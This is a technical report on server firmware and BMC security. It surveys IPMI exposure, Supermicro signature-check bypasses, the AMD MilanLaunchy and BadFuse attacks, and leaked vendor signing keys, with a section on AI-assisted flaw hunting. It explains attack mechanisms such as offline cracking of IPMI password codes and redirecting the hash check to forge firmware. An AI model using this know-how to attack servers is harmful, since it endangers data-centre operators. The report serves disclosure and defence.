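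Makers sometimes introduce the same error independently, without copying code. Moore found that three makers' separate IPMI implementations accepted commands sent without encryption or authentication, even after the session had agreed to use both. All three had misinterpreted the standard in the same way. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, published a related warning in April 2024 about session identifiers that an attacker could predict. Two years later Moore found predictable or fixed identifiers on 20,071 devices on the public internet and 29,149 inside corporate networks.

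The CERT/CC notice also contains each company's reply. Microsoft said its implementation was built on AMI's code and was unaffected because AMI was unaffected. That is reasonable, but it depends entirely on AMI's assessment, so a customer who relied on Microsoft's answer would be two steps away from whoever examined the code.

### A weakness in the standard itself

IPMI 2.0 dates from 2004, and one of its weaknesses, CVE-2013-4786, affects every product that follows it correctly. A login has four steps:

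1. The client and the BMC agree on the algorithms they will use.
2. The client sends a username and a random number.
3. The BMC replies with a random number of its own and an authentication code, which it calculates from the user's password.
4. The client sends back a code that proves it knows the password.

The BMC therefore reveals something derived from the password before the client has proved anything. In Moore's notation, the code is

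HMAC(K, SIDc | SIDm | Rc | Rm | GUID | role | user)

where HMAC is a one-way function, K is the password, the two SIDs are session numbers, the two Rs are the random numbers, GUID identifies the machine, and the last two terms are the requested privilege level and the username. An attacker who has started the login knows every term except K. The attacker can break off after the third step, guess passwords on separate hardware and compare the results. The BMC registers no failed login and so has no reason to lock the account.

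A maker cannot patch this flaw without breaking standard IPMI 2.0 logins, which require the BMC to send the code. Supermicro tried to work around it with its own mode, which used a password built into the firmware. According to Kerner, that mode became a way to bypass authentication. The remaining options are to turn IPMI off or to make the code useless to whoever captures it.

NVIDIA's offensive security team, which confirmed that a widely used BMC firmware package still has the weakness, notes that the attacker must know a valid username, so Moore recommends giving each device a unique username as well as a unique password. The password matters more. Moore found that HPE's factory passwords for iLO are either eight digits (100 million combinations) or eight characters from an alphabet of 34 (1.8 trillion). BTW Media reports that the security firm Lava needed about 32 seconds per captured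 code to try every password in the documented iLO format on eight GPUs. If that was the 34-symbol format, the same GPUs would need about 1.8 million years to try every possibility for a random password twice as long.

Moore's team found 694 iLO controllers, in 84 organisations, that still had their factory password. Of these, 669 were iLO 4 and only one was iLO 5. The newer generations may be no better, since the team had completely searched only the eight-digit format.

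Dark Reading's *Researcher HD Moore so far has discovered around 300,000 servers online* reports that when researchers first measured the problem, in 2013, they found 308,000 exposed BMCs. About 99,000 of these disclosed password codes, and 53,000 were at risk from a setting called cipher suite 0, which turns authentication off. *Many servers expose insecure out-of-band management interfaces to the Internet* reports a follow-up scan by Dan Farmer and HD Moore, which found 230,000 public BMCs. In 2026 Moore counted about 84,000, of which 24,129 disclosed codes but only 697 completed a login through cipher suite 0. The methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but makers and owners have nearly eliminated the cipher suite 0 weakness, which they could switch off. Disclosure of password codes is still common because the standard requires it.

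### How many controllers are open

Two groups measured exposure in 2026. Moore's Black Hat figures come from one survey of the public internet and one of internal networks. For the first, his team ran 79 searches on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and merged the results into a list of 170,869 addresses. Their scanner, OOBscan, tried 63 ports on each address, identified the product and ran only the checks that applied to it. About 126,000 addresses answered. The internal survey covered about 130,000 devices on the networks of runZero's customers.

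Moore then counted the devices that an attacker on the same network could take over without a credential, first with the known flaws and then with his new findings. Lava scanned the public internet for IPMI and did not count takeovers, but The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that 24,650 interfaces disclosed password hashes.

| Survey | Devices | Open without a credential, before and after | Disclosing password codes |
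|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, Black Hat, public | 125,430 | 2.0% → 22.9% | 23,288 (18.6%) |
| Moore, Black Hat, internal | 130,448 | 8.3% → 29.2% | 61,817 (47.4%) |
| Moore, DEF CON, public | – | 8% → 21% | 19% |
| Moore, DEF CON, internal | – | 12% → 30% | 46% |
| Lava, public | 36,872 | – | 24,650 (66.9%) |

Both groups found about 24,000 public interfaces that disclose password codes. Their percentages differ because Lava divided by the interfaces that responded to IPMI, while Moore divided by all devices that responded, including those with IPMI turned off. Moore's figure is 59.4% when he divides by only the devices that responded to IPMI.

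According to a footnote on Moore's DEF CON slides, the percentages there include default and weak passwords, which partly explains why they differ from the Black Hat figures. The starting points are higher because many devices were already open in this sense before 2026. But the public figure ends at 21%, below the 22.9% given by the narrower Black Hat definition. The DEF CON talk may have used a different set of devices, but Moore does not reconcile the two figures. The Black Hat slides also give two totals for public devices that answer IPMI, 40,634 and 50,945.

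In the press, TechSpot gives a third set of figures, with 86,000 exposed BMCs, 54% of them with at least one critical vulnerability, and up to 75,000 open to CVE-2013-4786. The 75,000 is about three times the figure from either Moore's slides or Lava, and the discrepancy is unexplained. The slides are the better source because they show what Moore counted.

About 22% of the public addresses that answered Moore's scan were honeypots, decoys that researchers and defenders set up to attract attackers. The scanner recognised them and ran no checks on them, but Moore kept them in the total. Excluding them raises the public figure from 22.9% to about 29%, close to the internal figure. The rates for the older flaws still differ, at about 2.5% for public machines and 8.3% for internal ones. Moore attributes the lower public rates to survivor bias, which is plausible because attackers find the weakest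 public machines first, and the owners then repair or disconnect them.

Neither survey is a random sample. Shodan finds only the products its users know how to search for, and runZero's customers are organisations that already pay for a tool to list their equipment. They may manage their equipment better than average, or they may have bought the tool because they had lost track of it. More than half of the BMCs that responded to Lava were Supermicro's, but BTW Media points out that this is a share of responses. Nobody can calculate a defect rate from it without knowing how many Supermicro servers are in use.

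The firms also benefit from alarming numbers. runZero's advisory includes a search query for use in its own product, and the industrial security company Dragos has since bought runZero. Eclypsium sells firmware security tools. But OOBscan is free and open, so other researchers can repeat the public scan. Two separate firms support the broad finding that tens of thousands of BMCs are on the public internet. Until the vendors publish their advisories, Moore is the only source for the exact share that an attacker could take over.

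Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers* adds that over 30% of the codes Lava captured matched passwords from ordinary word lists or predictable factory formats. At that rate, more than 7,000 of the 24,650 interfaces would have passwords an attacker could quickly work out. Lava also reported that attackers were already trying to break into exposed BMCs. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, reports that the exposed machines are in company, cloud and AI data centres.

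### What the new flaws consist of

Moore's 123 confirmed findings cover 31 vendors. H3C and Dell had 12 each, Lantronix 11, and Eaton, Huawei and Supermicro nine each. Lantronix and Eaton are better known for remote consoles and power equipment than for servers, so the total covers more than server flaws. Moore rated nine findings critical, 14 high and the remaining 100 medium or lower.

Most of the flaws require a login first, as Moore also told the press, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. He found four sequences that start without a login, on three vendors' firmware. This small number of severe flaws in widely used code caused the sharp rise in his percentages, which would fall again quickly if owners installed a fix.

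Vendors have been slow to publish. Moore's team drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors, and in December 2026 runZero was still promising on its summary page to publish technical details when the coordinated disclosures end. The page listed OpenBMC, AMI MegaRAC, Supermicro, HPE, Dell, H3C, Fujitsu and Raritan as affected.

### What language models changed

Moore used AI language models for much of the work. His team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, unpacked them, and translated the machine code back into something close to source code. Several models then read the same file and noted possible flaws. The team tried to disprove each one, first by rereading the code, then in an emulator and sometimes on a real server.

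Between 1 July and 2 August 2026 the work used 38 billion tokens, the units of text that models process. The models generated only 161 million of them, and the rest was stored text that they reread. Moore does not say what this cost. At assumed prices of $0.50 per million reread tokens and $25 per million generated tokens, similar to those of leading models in late 2025, the month would have cost about $23,000, or roughly $190 per confirmed finding. This estimate excludes the team's salaries, the hardware and the higher price of reading text for the first time.

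Measuring exposure on networks used half of the tokens, and drafting advisories used 10%. Unpacking and analysing firmware took 5%, and developing exploits took 6%. An attacker would not need to measure exposure or draft advisories and could stop at the first exploitable flaw, so an attack could cost much less.

Most of the 620 leads that the team raised in its vendor audits failed. The team wrote up 396 experiments that did not confirm a flaw, about three for each of the 123 flaws it did confirm. In a tally from July, 273 of 313 leads under investigation were still blocked. Some false leads were refuted late. Of five examples that Moore gives, three became draft advisories and two reached a vendor, with caveats, so the vendor's staff had to do part of the checking. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) describes a real flaw that the project came across, a Lenovo privilege escalation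 that already had a CVE number from 2024.

Moore also gave one module of iLO 4's firmware to eight AI models and checked their answers line by line against the code. Six of the 12 issues he tracked appeared in all eight models' answers, and two appeared in only one model's answers each. He recommends counting agreement between models to filter out mistakes, but on this module a strict majority rule would have discarded three of the 12 issues.

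NVIDIA's specialists had earlier examined a single BMC firmware package. Working from an image of the device, without source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. They clearly needed no AI model, and their results went deeper than most of Moore's. Moore's method has made it easier to examine many vendors at once, but it still needed experts to decide which leads were real. One project by a very experienced researcher is also weak evidence of what less skilled people could do with the same models.

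### The same problem in UEFI firmware

CVE-2026-97631, a flaw found with the help of AI and disclosed late in 2026, is in EDK II, an open-source toolkit for building UEFI firmware. ilSoftware.it's *UEFI, falla nel PXE nascosta per 16 anni* lists AMI, Insyde and Phoenix among the suppliers that build on EDK II, along with Microsoft's own variant. The flaw is in the code for starting a computer over the network, which data centres do to install operating systems on many servers. A malformed error message can overwrite the firmware's memory, and under certain conditions an attacker can run code before the operating system loads.

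Reyes (2026) reports in *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot* that AI models from Google and Anthropic found the flaw independently. ilSoftware.it gives its age as about 16 years. No attacks are known, but if two groups found the same old defect separately, a third could have done so without telling anyone.

TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reports that Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google, who found the flaw, had arranged to keep it private until January 2027 so that suppliers and server makers could prepare. AMI then published a fix and a description of the flaw, and the project behind EDK II had to issue its advisory early. Server makers lost their head start, and attackers could study the fix before most owners could install it.

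The immediate danger is smaller than the headlines suggest. ilSoftware.it notes that an internet connection alone does not expose a server to attack. The attacker has to get a message to the machine while it is booting over the network, and if the installation network is well separated, the attacker must already have access to it. Reyes reported on 2 December that the corrected source code was available and that vendors were still releasing their firmware.

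Owners tracking such flaws cannot rely on a single CVE number. In a CERT/CC note updated on 8 September 2026, Sarvepalli describes a flaw in a UEFI shell, a command-line tool that runs before the operating system. AMI confirmed that it was affected, under one CVE number, the day after CERT/CC notified it. Cisco replied five months later that its servers had a variation of the same problem, to which it had given its own number. A search for AMI's number alone could miss the Cisco servers.

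## How a server can be made to accept forged firmware

Avocent's update routine tested only a checksum. Other server makers check a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. But between January 2025 and January 2026, Supermicro fixed five flaws that let forged firmware pass such a check, and in 2026 two researchers defeated a similar check in AMD processors. In each case the signature was genuine but the machine ran code that the signature did not cover, so no one had to break the cryptography or steal a key.

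### The normal check

The check relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint completely. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, a study for the firmware security company Binarly, describes how Supermicro's BMCs use it. With the vendor's part added, the sequence is:

1. The vendor calculates the hash of the firmware image, h = H(image). Supermicro usually uses SHA-512, which gives 512 bits.
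2. The vendor signs h with its private key and puts the signature in the image file.
3. An administrator uploads the file. The BMC's running firmware calculates the hash again from the bytes it received.
4. The BMC uses the vendor's public key, which it keeps in its own flash chip, to test whether the signature matches that hash.
5. If they match, the BMC writes the image to flash.
6. At the next start, a root of trust checks the first program before running it. That program should check the next one, and so on.

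Each step depends on something that the signature itself cannot guarantee:

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Signing | Nobody but the vendor can use the private key |
| Hashing | The hash covers every byte that will later run |
| Testing the signature | The running firmware is honest, and the stored public key is the vendor's |
| Writing to flash | The BMC writes the same bytes that it checked |
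| Start-up check | The owner or maker has turned it on, and it covers every program, not just the first |

The iLOBleed implant broke the assumption that firmware reports its updates accurately, since the infected controller reported updates that it had not installed. Thieves who steal a vendor's signing key break the assumption that only the vendor can sign its firmware. The Supermicro flaws are in the step that hashes the firmware image.

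### How a genuine signature can cover the wrong bytes

A firmware image has several regions, such as start-up code, an operating system kernel and a file system. Some regions hold settings that change in use, so the vendor cannot sign them. The image therefore contains a table listing each region's position and length, which the BMC uses to determine what to hash. But the table is part of the uploaded file, so the BMC has to use it before verifying anything.

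A simplified firmware image with four regions shows why this is dangerous. In the genuine version, the signature covers regions 1, 2 and 3, and region 4 is empty.

| Region | Genuine image | Forged image |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start-up code | Vendor's code | Vendor's code |
| 2. Table | Vendor's table | Attacker's table |
| 3. Operating system | Vendor's system | Attacker's system |
| 4. Spare space | Empty | Copies of the vendor's table and system |

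The vendor signed H(region 1 + region 2 + region 3), where + joins the regions in order. The attacker's table points the BMC to the copies in region 4 instead of to regions 2 and 3. The BMC therefore hashes the vendor's start-up code, table and system in the right order, gets the hash that the vendor signed, and accepts the file. But when it starts, it runs whatever is in region 3.

The trick works because the hash depends on the bytes and their order but not on where in the file the BMC found them. A verifier can prevent it by keeping the list of regions in its own code, checking a separate signature on the table before using it, or hashing the entire file as one block.

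### Five flaws on two kinds of board

Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's offensive security team reported the original flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro published fixes in January 2025. On boards such as the X12STW-F, the BMC searched the uploaded file for a table of regions and used the first one it found, without restricting where those regions could be. Tereshkin also reported two memory errors in the image-reading code that could let a malformed file run code on the BMC.

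Supermicro responded to CVE-2024-10237 by restricting the positions a table could list and the regions that could count as signed. Binarly concluded in *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (July 2025) that these rules would not stop every bypass. The BMC still used the first table it found, and a table with a single permitted entry could cover all the genuine bytes at once. Ivanov used this to replace the BMC's start-up code, and the bypass was assigned CVE-2025-7937.

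CVE-2025-6198 affects a different design, which Ivanov studied on the X13SEM-F. In this design, the table is always in the same place, and the BMC checks it inside OP-TEE, an environment isolated from its main operating system. The isolation did not prevent forgery because nothing limited what the table could list. Ivanov changed 512 bytes of the kernel, and the BMC accepted the image, wrote it to flash and ran it.

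That board also has a root of trust, which should have caught the change at start-up, but its check covered only the start-up code, not the kernel. Binarly had earlier found that Supermicro used test keys in parts of this check, and Supermicro had replied that additional logic authenticated the image with production keys. CVE-2025-6198 was a flaw in the image authentication, so an owner could not rely on either check to make up for the other.

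In September 2025 Supermicro patched both designs in similar ways. The new rules required the table to be in its expected place and one of its entries to cover that place. They did not require the table in use to be the one the vendor had signed. An attacker could satisfy the second rule with a token entry while the genuine table was elsewhere in the file. On the X12STW-F, the new version also dropped the rules that Supermicro had added after the original flaw. Binarly again got forged images accepted on both boards.

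| Flaw | Public since | Board and version that accepted a forged image | What it defeats | Supermicro's fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | X12STW-F, 01.05.15 | The original check | 01.05.29 |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | X12STW-F, 01.06.17 | The fix for CVE-2024-10237 | 01.07.03 |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | X13SEM-F, 01.03.47 | The original check in the other design, and the start-up check | 01.05.01 |
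| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | X12STW-F, 01.07.09 | The fix for CVE-2025-7937 | 01.08.08 |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | X13SEM-F, 01.05.02 | The fix for CVE-2025-6198, and the start-up check | 01.06.10 |

These are only the boards Binarly studied. Supermicro's January 2026 bulletin lists about 120 boards and management modules, and the fixed version varies by product line.

Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, judged that the January 2026 versions had finally fixed the problem. The X12STW-F now requires the table it reads to be the one the signature covers, which removes the cause. The X13SEM-F allows entries to start only at the beginning of the image or at the signature, so nobody can alter the start-up code, kernel or file system without changing the hash.

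Ivanov could not explain why Supermicro put the X13SEM-F's new rules in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of OP-TEE, and was concerned that an intruder who already has root on the BMC could bypass them. The fix stops someone who has only the BMC's administrator password, but it may not stop someone who has broken into the BMC through another flaw.

### Access, severity and evidence of attacks

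An attacker first needs administrator rights on either the BMC or the host's operating system. Forged firmware then lets the attacker keep access after the owner changes the passwords and reinstalls the system. If the in-band channel is open, a customer renting a bare-metal server could leave forged firmware on it for the next customer.

Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* points out that the attacker could also trick an administrator into installing the file. Binarly advises owners to download firmware only from the vendor and compare its hash with the published one. This keeps a careful administrator from installing a forged file, but it doesn't stop an intruder who uploads one directly.

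Supermicro rates all four of the flaws that Binarly found at 7.2 out of 10, and Binarly's advisories give the same score to CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-12007. OpenCVE (2025), which keeps a history of changes to the public records, shows that Supermicro raised CVE-2025-7937 from 6.6 on 25 September 2025, after it stopped classing the attack as highly complex. Supermicro first scored CVE-2025-6198 at 6.4, assuming that a user had to take part in the attack.

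CISA scored CVE-2025-12007 higher, at 8.4, according to MITRE's official record of the flaw, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026). Supermicro scored the flaw for an attacker on the network with high privileges, while CISA scored it for one on the machine with no privileges. Binarly's account of the access required is closer to Supermicro's assumption.

Supermicro and Binarly agree on the mechanism. Supermicro's September bulletin describes a crafted image that redirects the check to a fake table in the unsigned region. Binarly emphasizes the consequences more, which include complete control of the BMC, access to the host and a foothold for attacks on other machines. Its assessment follows from what a BMC can do, though Binarly also sells a product that detects these flaws.

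Supermicro said in all three bulletins that it knew of no malicious use. CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-7937 on 20 September 2025 (GCVE, 2025) and no exploitation of the two newest flaws on 17 January 2026. The only contrary claim is in *CVE-2025-7937* (2025), a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. The page reproduces an entry from a third-party list, KEVIntel, that marks the flaw as exploited with a confidence of 0.70. The entry names no victim and describes no incident. It is dated 25 September 2025, the day after Ivanov published a working demonstration, and may reflect only that demonstration.

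So there is no confirmed attack. This is only mild reassurance, because few owners inspect the contents of their flash chips.

### Why the patches kept failing

Ivanov writes that fixing what was essentially one issue took more than a year and three full release cycles. Supermicro's first two rounds of fixes blocked the particular image that researchers had sent in, but the BMC still relied on a table it had not verified. Each new rule about the table still allowed some arrangement that misdirected the hash. On 16 October 2025, Binarly reported CVE-2025-12007, which bypasses a fix from only a month earlier.

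Supermicro's range made this worse because, as Binarly found, it used three different ways of checking firmware. The January 2025 bulletin listed the X13SEM-F as fixed in version 01.03.38, but Binarly later got version 01.03.47 to accept a forged image. Supermicro had evidently repaired the design where Tereshkin found the flaw without finding the same mistake in another. The September bulletin lists the X12STW-F under both flaws, with a different fixed version for each, so an owner who stopped at 01.07.01 was still exposed to CVE-2025-7937.

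On the X12STL-F, the list of regions to hash is part of the BMC's own code, so an uploaded table cannot change it. Supermicro therefore already had a design that avoided the flaw while it was patching other boards. It is unclear why Supermicro did not use this design everywhere, but convenience is a likely reason, because layouts differ between boards and versions and a table lets one verifier handle them all.

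But on the X12STL-F, Binarly connected a programming device to the flash chip and ran untrusted firmware. This worked because the root of trust was off, although the board's ASPEED AST2600 chip supports one. The X12STL-F therefore had the better update check and the X13SEM-F had the better start-up check, which a buyer could not tell from the brand or the price list.

### What rollback protection adds

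A correct signature check still accepts old firmware, because the vendor signed it. An intruder can therefore install an older version with a known flaw, as Amnpardaz warned about HPE's servers. Rollback protection prevents this by blocking any version below a minimum. The device usually stores the minimum in fuses or protected memory, and the vendor raises it when fixing a serious flaw.

The X13SEM-F lacked this protection until January 2026. Binarly found that a board with the September fix still accepted version 01.03.47, the version on which Ivanov had demonstrated CVE-2025-6198. An attacker could therefore have bypassed the September fix without finding a new vulnerability.

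The January 2026 versions refuse older images, but only as a side effect of the new rules, which do not allow regions at the positions those images use. If researchers find a flaw in a version with the new layout, Supermicro will need another way to block downgrades to it. Ivanov recommends replacing the signing key, since a BMC that holds only the new public key would reject everything signed with the old key. Supermicro had not done so on either board.

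Rollback protection has drawbacks for operators too. They cannot return to the previous version if a new one makes servers unstable. Upgrades may also need an extra step, as on some Supermicro boards, which require a transitional version before the fixed one. These drawbacks are probably among the reasons makers leave the protection off by default, as HPE did with iLO 5.

### MilanLaunchy, a flaw below the firmware

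All these checks run in software that the vendor can replace, but the start of the chain normally cannot change. AMD's EPYC server processors contain a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which starts before the main cores. Its first program, the boot ROM, is built into the silicon. The boot ROM loads the next program, the bootloader, from the SPI flash chip on the motherboard and runs it only if AMD's signature is valid.

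Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, got their own code past this check on Milan, the third generation of EPYC. They named the attack MilanLaunchy. AMD had encrypted some of its firmware, so the boot ROM had to decrypt the bootloader as well as verify it, and on Milan the signature covered the encrypted version. Shen and Qin compared this with other generations:

| Generation | What AMD authenticates | Effect of a changed decryption key |
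|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | The decrypted code | The signature fails |
| Milan (Zen 3) | The encrypted code | The signature is still valid, but different code runs |
| Zen 4 and Zen 5 | The encrypted code, plus a hash of the decrypted code | The hash does not match |

Milan has a separate check on the decryption key, but the check uses a secret that is the same in every Milan processor. Anyone who extracts that secret from one chip can make all the others accept a changed key.

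Decrypting a program with the wrong key normally produces random data, so an attacker has to try about 2ⁿ keys to get a chosen value in the first n bits. One instruction for this processor is 32 bits long and takes about 2³², or 4.3 billion, attempts. Shen and Qin needed a few minutes on average. Two chosen instructions would take 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is infeasible, but one was enough because it could make the processor jump to code they had placed elsewhere in its memory.

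Researchers demonstrated the attack on EPYC 7413 processors in a TYAN motherboard, writing the altered flash contents through the board's BMC. The server then started its operating system normally. An intruder who controls the BMC on a board like this one can therefore subvert the processor's root of trust without the owner seeing anything unusual. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks are not affected because they use NVIDIA's own CPUs.

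AMD cannot change the boot ROM in processors it has already sold, and Milan has no rollback protection for the bootloader, so an attacker can always reinstall an old bootloader with a genuine signature. In 2021, AMD responded by ending its distribution of encrypted firmware and raising the bootloader's security version number. An attacker can still run the old version but can no longer make the processor report it as the new one.

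It does this with a chain of hashes. Each processor has a secret seed in its fuses, which serves as the seed for version 255, and the seed for each lower version is the hash of the one above:

seed(v − 1) = H(seed(v))

The boot ROM gives a bootloader only the seed for its own version. Because nobody can reverse the hash, old firmware can calculate the seeds of still older versions but not of newer ones. The processor derives a key from this seed and uses it to sign its attestation reports, which show a customer what firmware the processor runs.

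Shen and Qin then defeated this protection with a second attack, BadFuse. Milan stops firmware from reading the fuses that hold the original seed, but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin could work out the whole seed by setting fuses one at a time and observing whether the derived key changed. With the seed, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not released.

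Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors have the same flawed boot ROM but no version-bound keys, so their owners cannot use attestation to confirm a fix. EPYC owners who do not use attestation have the same problem in practice. Shen and Qin warn that a seller or intermediary could attack either group by installing the altered bootloader before delivery, and the machine would start as usual. MilanLaunchy also bypasses Platform Secure Boot, which ties an AMD processor to firmware signed by the server's maker, though most motherboard makers leave that feature unconfigured anyway.

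AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls this a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. For the Threadripper PRO processors, it offers no new firmware and recommends using platform controls, where available, to prevent unauthorised changes to the flash chip. AMD (2021) originally rated the underlying flaw, CVE-2021-26315, at 6.9 (medium), after Shawn Hoffman of Microsoft reported it, and listed 1.0.0.4 as the fixed release. Requiring 1.0.0.4 or later would satisfy both advisories.

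AMD is right that the attack does not work against its newer firmware, but this gives little protection to an owner whose attacker can choose which firmware the processor loads. AMD's response to BadFuse has the same problem. According to Shen and Qin, AMD told them on 29 April 2026 that no action was necessary, because an attacker would first have to use MilanLaunchy, which relied on a flaw that was already public. But that flaw is permanent on Milan, so an attacker with write access to the flash chip can always use MilanLaunchy first.

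For these machines, protecting the flash chip matters more than the firmware version shown on the screen. Shen and Qin recommend manually rewriting the chip with an official image. A compromised BMC can fake an update, so a second-hand server is best reflashed with a programming device attached to the chip.

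## What attackers gain by breaching a hardware vendor

A flaw in the signature check made it possible to install forged firmware on a Supermicro BMC. An attacker who breaches the vendor may not need such a flaw, because the vendor holds the source code, the signing keys and the servers from which customers download updates.

### Source code: the Gigabyte theft

In the first week of August 2021, ransomware hit Gigabyte, which makes servers and PC motherboards. SoyaCincau's *Gigabyte hit with a ransomware attack, 112GB of data allegedly stolen* (2021) reports that the company confirmed the attack but did not say whether the intruders had taken data. A group called RansomEXX claimed to have stolen 112 GB. In its ransom note, quoted in Security Affairs' *RansomEXX ransomware hit computer manufacturer and distributor GIGABYTE*, the group said that many of the files were covered by confidentiality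 agreements with Intel, AMD and AMI, and listed an AMI code server among their sources. The group soon published a first 7 GB, which according to TechPowerUp included confidential AMD documents and the source code of an Intel management program.

Attackers stole the firmware supplier AMI's source code by breaching Gigabyte. A firmware supplier has to share code with many server makers, so a thief can target whichever of them is easiest to break into.

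Eclypsium learned of the leak a year later, in August 2022. Its report *BMC&C* says the company's researchers confirmed that the files were genuine and started looking for flaws in case criminals were doing the same. This work uncovered the MegaRAC login bypass and code injection flaw of 2023.

Attackers could also have developed an exploit from the leaked code. Eclypsium suggests they may not have because RansomEXX had forgotten to link the last part of the archive and downloads kept failing. The researchers noticed that all the linked parts were exactly the same size, which is unusual for the last one, and found the missing part by guessing its filename. They then wrote scripts to cope with the failed downloads. A patient group could have done the same, and RansomEXX had the complete files from the start. Once the researchers had the code, they developed a working exploit within hours.

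In July 2023 Eclypsium had no evidence that anyone was exploiting these flaws. In 2025 CISA confirmed attacks on a later MegaRAC flaw, but Eclypsium had already published a description of it, so the attackers did not need the stolen code.

Eclypsium also points out that researchers could find the same flaws by decompiling the firmware customers already have. Moore's team did this with language models for dozens of vendors in 2026, which makes stolen source code less valuable for finding bugs than it was in 2021. But source code archives can contain things a firmware image does not, such as private keys.

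### Signing keys: the MSI breach

In March 2023 a group called Money Message broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops. Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report* says that the group claimed to have stolen 1.5 TB of data and demanded $4 million, and that MSI confirmed the attack in a filing with the Taiwan Stock Exchange. The group said MSI did not pay, and then published the files.

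Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports that the leak included private keys for signing the firmware images of 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166. Several press reports gave the Boot Guard figure as 116.

Boot Guard is Intel's protection for the first firmware that the processor runs. It works in four steps:

1. The maker burns a hash of its public key into fuses in the chipset.
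2. When the computer starts, a small program signed by Intel runs before the firmware and uses that hash to check the maker's first signed file, the Key Manifest.
3. The Key Manifest contains the hash of a second public key, which verifies another file, the Boot Policy Manifest.
4. The Boot Policy Manifest contains the hash of the first block of UEFI firmware, which must match the code in the flash chip.

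Boot Guard is meant to stop a server from running altered firmware that an attacker has written to its flash chip. Anyone with the private keys can sign new manifests for altered firmware, and the processor will accept that firmware. The attacker still has to write it to the chip, but administrator rights or a compromised BMC may be enough.

Most of the affected MSI products appear to be consumer machines. TechPowerUp describes Binarly's list as gaming laptops and mobile workstations. Binarly says the leak also weakens Boot Guard on some devices from Intel, Lenovo, Supermicro and others that use Intel's 11th, 12th and 13th generation processors. Intel sells those processors mainly for laptops and desktops. Supermicro told PC Gamer that, based on its review at the time, its products were unaffected (*Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*).

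The two companies may partly be talking about different keys. Binarly also found Supermicro and Intel devices that used a Boot Guard key from an earlier leak at a Lenovo manufacturing company in September 2022. It suspects that Intel generates keys for its customers, which would explain why two makers shared one. But Binarly names Supermicro under the MSI leak as well, and neither company has published a list of server models that would settle this.

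Binarly compared MSI's published firmware images with earlier releases and concluded that nobody had planted malicious code in them. The intruders evidently wanted a ransom, but the leaked keys remain useful to anyone who downloaded them.

A vendor can also leak its keys without a breach. In March 2025, researcher Thierry Laurion told Binarly that Clevo, a Taiwanese laptop maker, appeared to have included Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) lists the package's contents as manuals, internal tools, firmware images and the keys.

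Google researchers found that AMD processors, including server models, checked microcode signatures with an example key published in a US government standard. Microcode controls how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD used the same key from the first Zen generation to at least the fourth, so the researchers could make microcode updates that the processors accepted as genuine.

### Test keys in finished products: PKfail

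UEFI Secure Boot checks the programs that start the operating system. It keeps a list of trusted signers, called db, and a list of blocked programs and signers, called dbx. A Key Exchange Key authorises changes to both lists, and the Platform Key authorises changes to the Key Exchange Key. Whoever has the private half of the Platform Key can therefore add themselves to the trusted signers.

AMI gave its customers a sample Platform Key for testing, in a certificate named "DO NOT TRUST", and expected them to replace it, but many did not. In January 2023 somebody, probably an employee of an ODM, published source code on GitHub that included the private half of one of these keys. According to Binarly's *PKfail untrusted platform keys undermine Secure Boot on UEFI ecosystem*, only a four-character password protected the key file, which remained public until June 2023.

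Binarly disclosed the problem in July 2024 and listed almost 900 affected devices. More than 10% of the firmware images in its collection used an untrusted Platform Key, and the affected images dated from May 2012 to June 2024. Matrosov and Pagani put the number of products with the leaked key itself at 364, while CCStartup puts it at about 490 models, out of 972 with any test key.

The public could also upload firmware for checking. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 images (7.8%). By October 2025, the share had risen to 10.5% of 13,125 images. People who suspect a problem are more likely to upload their firmware, so neither figure shows how common the keys are on devices in use.

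According to CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), Fujitsu said that its affected products were data centre servers. Supermicro said that its latest BIOS versions fixed the problem in its affected products. Intel said that it no longer supported the listed products.

AMI replied that it supplies test keys for development, not manufacturing, and CERT/CC lists it as not affected. AMI's reply is fair because the makers were supposed to replace the keys, but CERT/CC notes that nothing in the firmware prevents a test key from working in a finished product. A warning in a certificate's name is a weak safeguard if the machine starts normally anyway. Phoenix, a competitor of AMI, said that every independent firmware supplier has had at least one customer who failed to replace test keys.

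PKfail is an inherited flaw, and no attacker broke in to plant the test keys. One of the keys then leaked on GitHub, so any attacker with sufficient access to an affected machine could use it.

### Why leaked keys are hard to revoke

| Key | Where its public half or hash is | How to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot Guard key | Fuses in the chipset | Impossible on a machine already sold |
| Firmware image signing key | Usually the firmware itself | An update that trusts only a new key, on every machine |
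| Secure Boot Platform Key | Firmware settings in flash | A firmware update, or a change by the owner |
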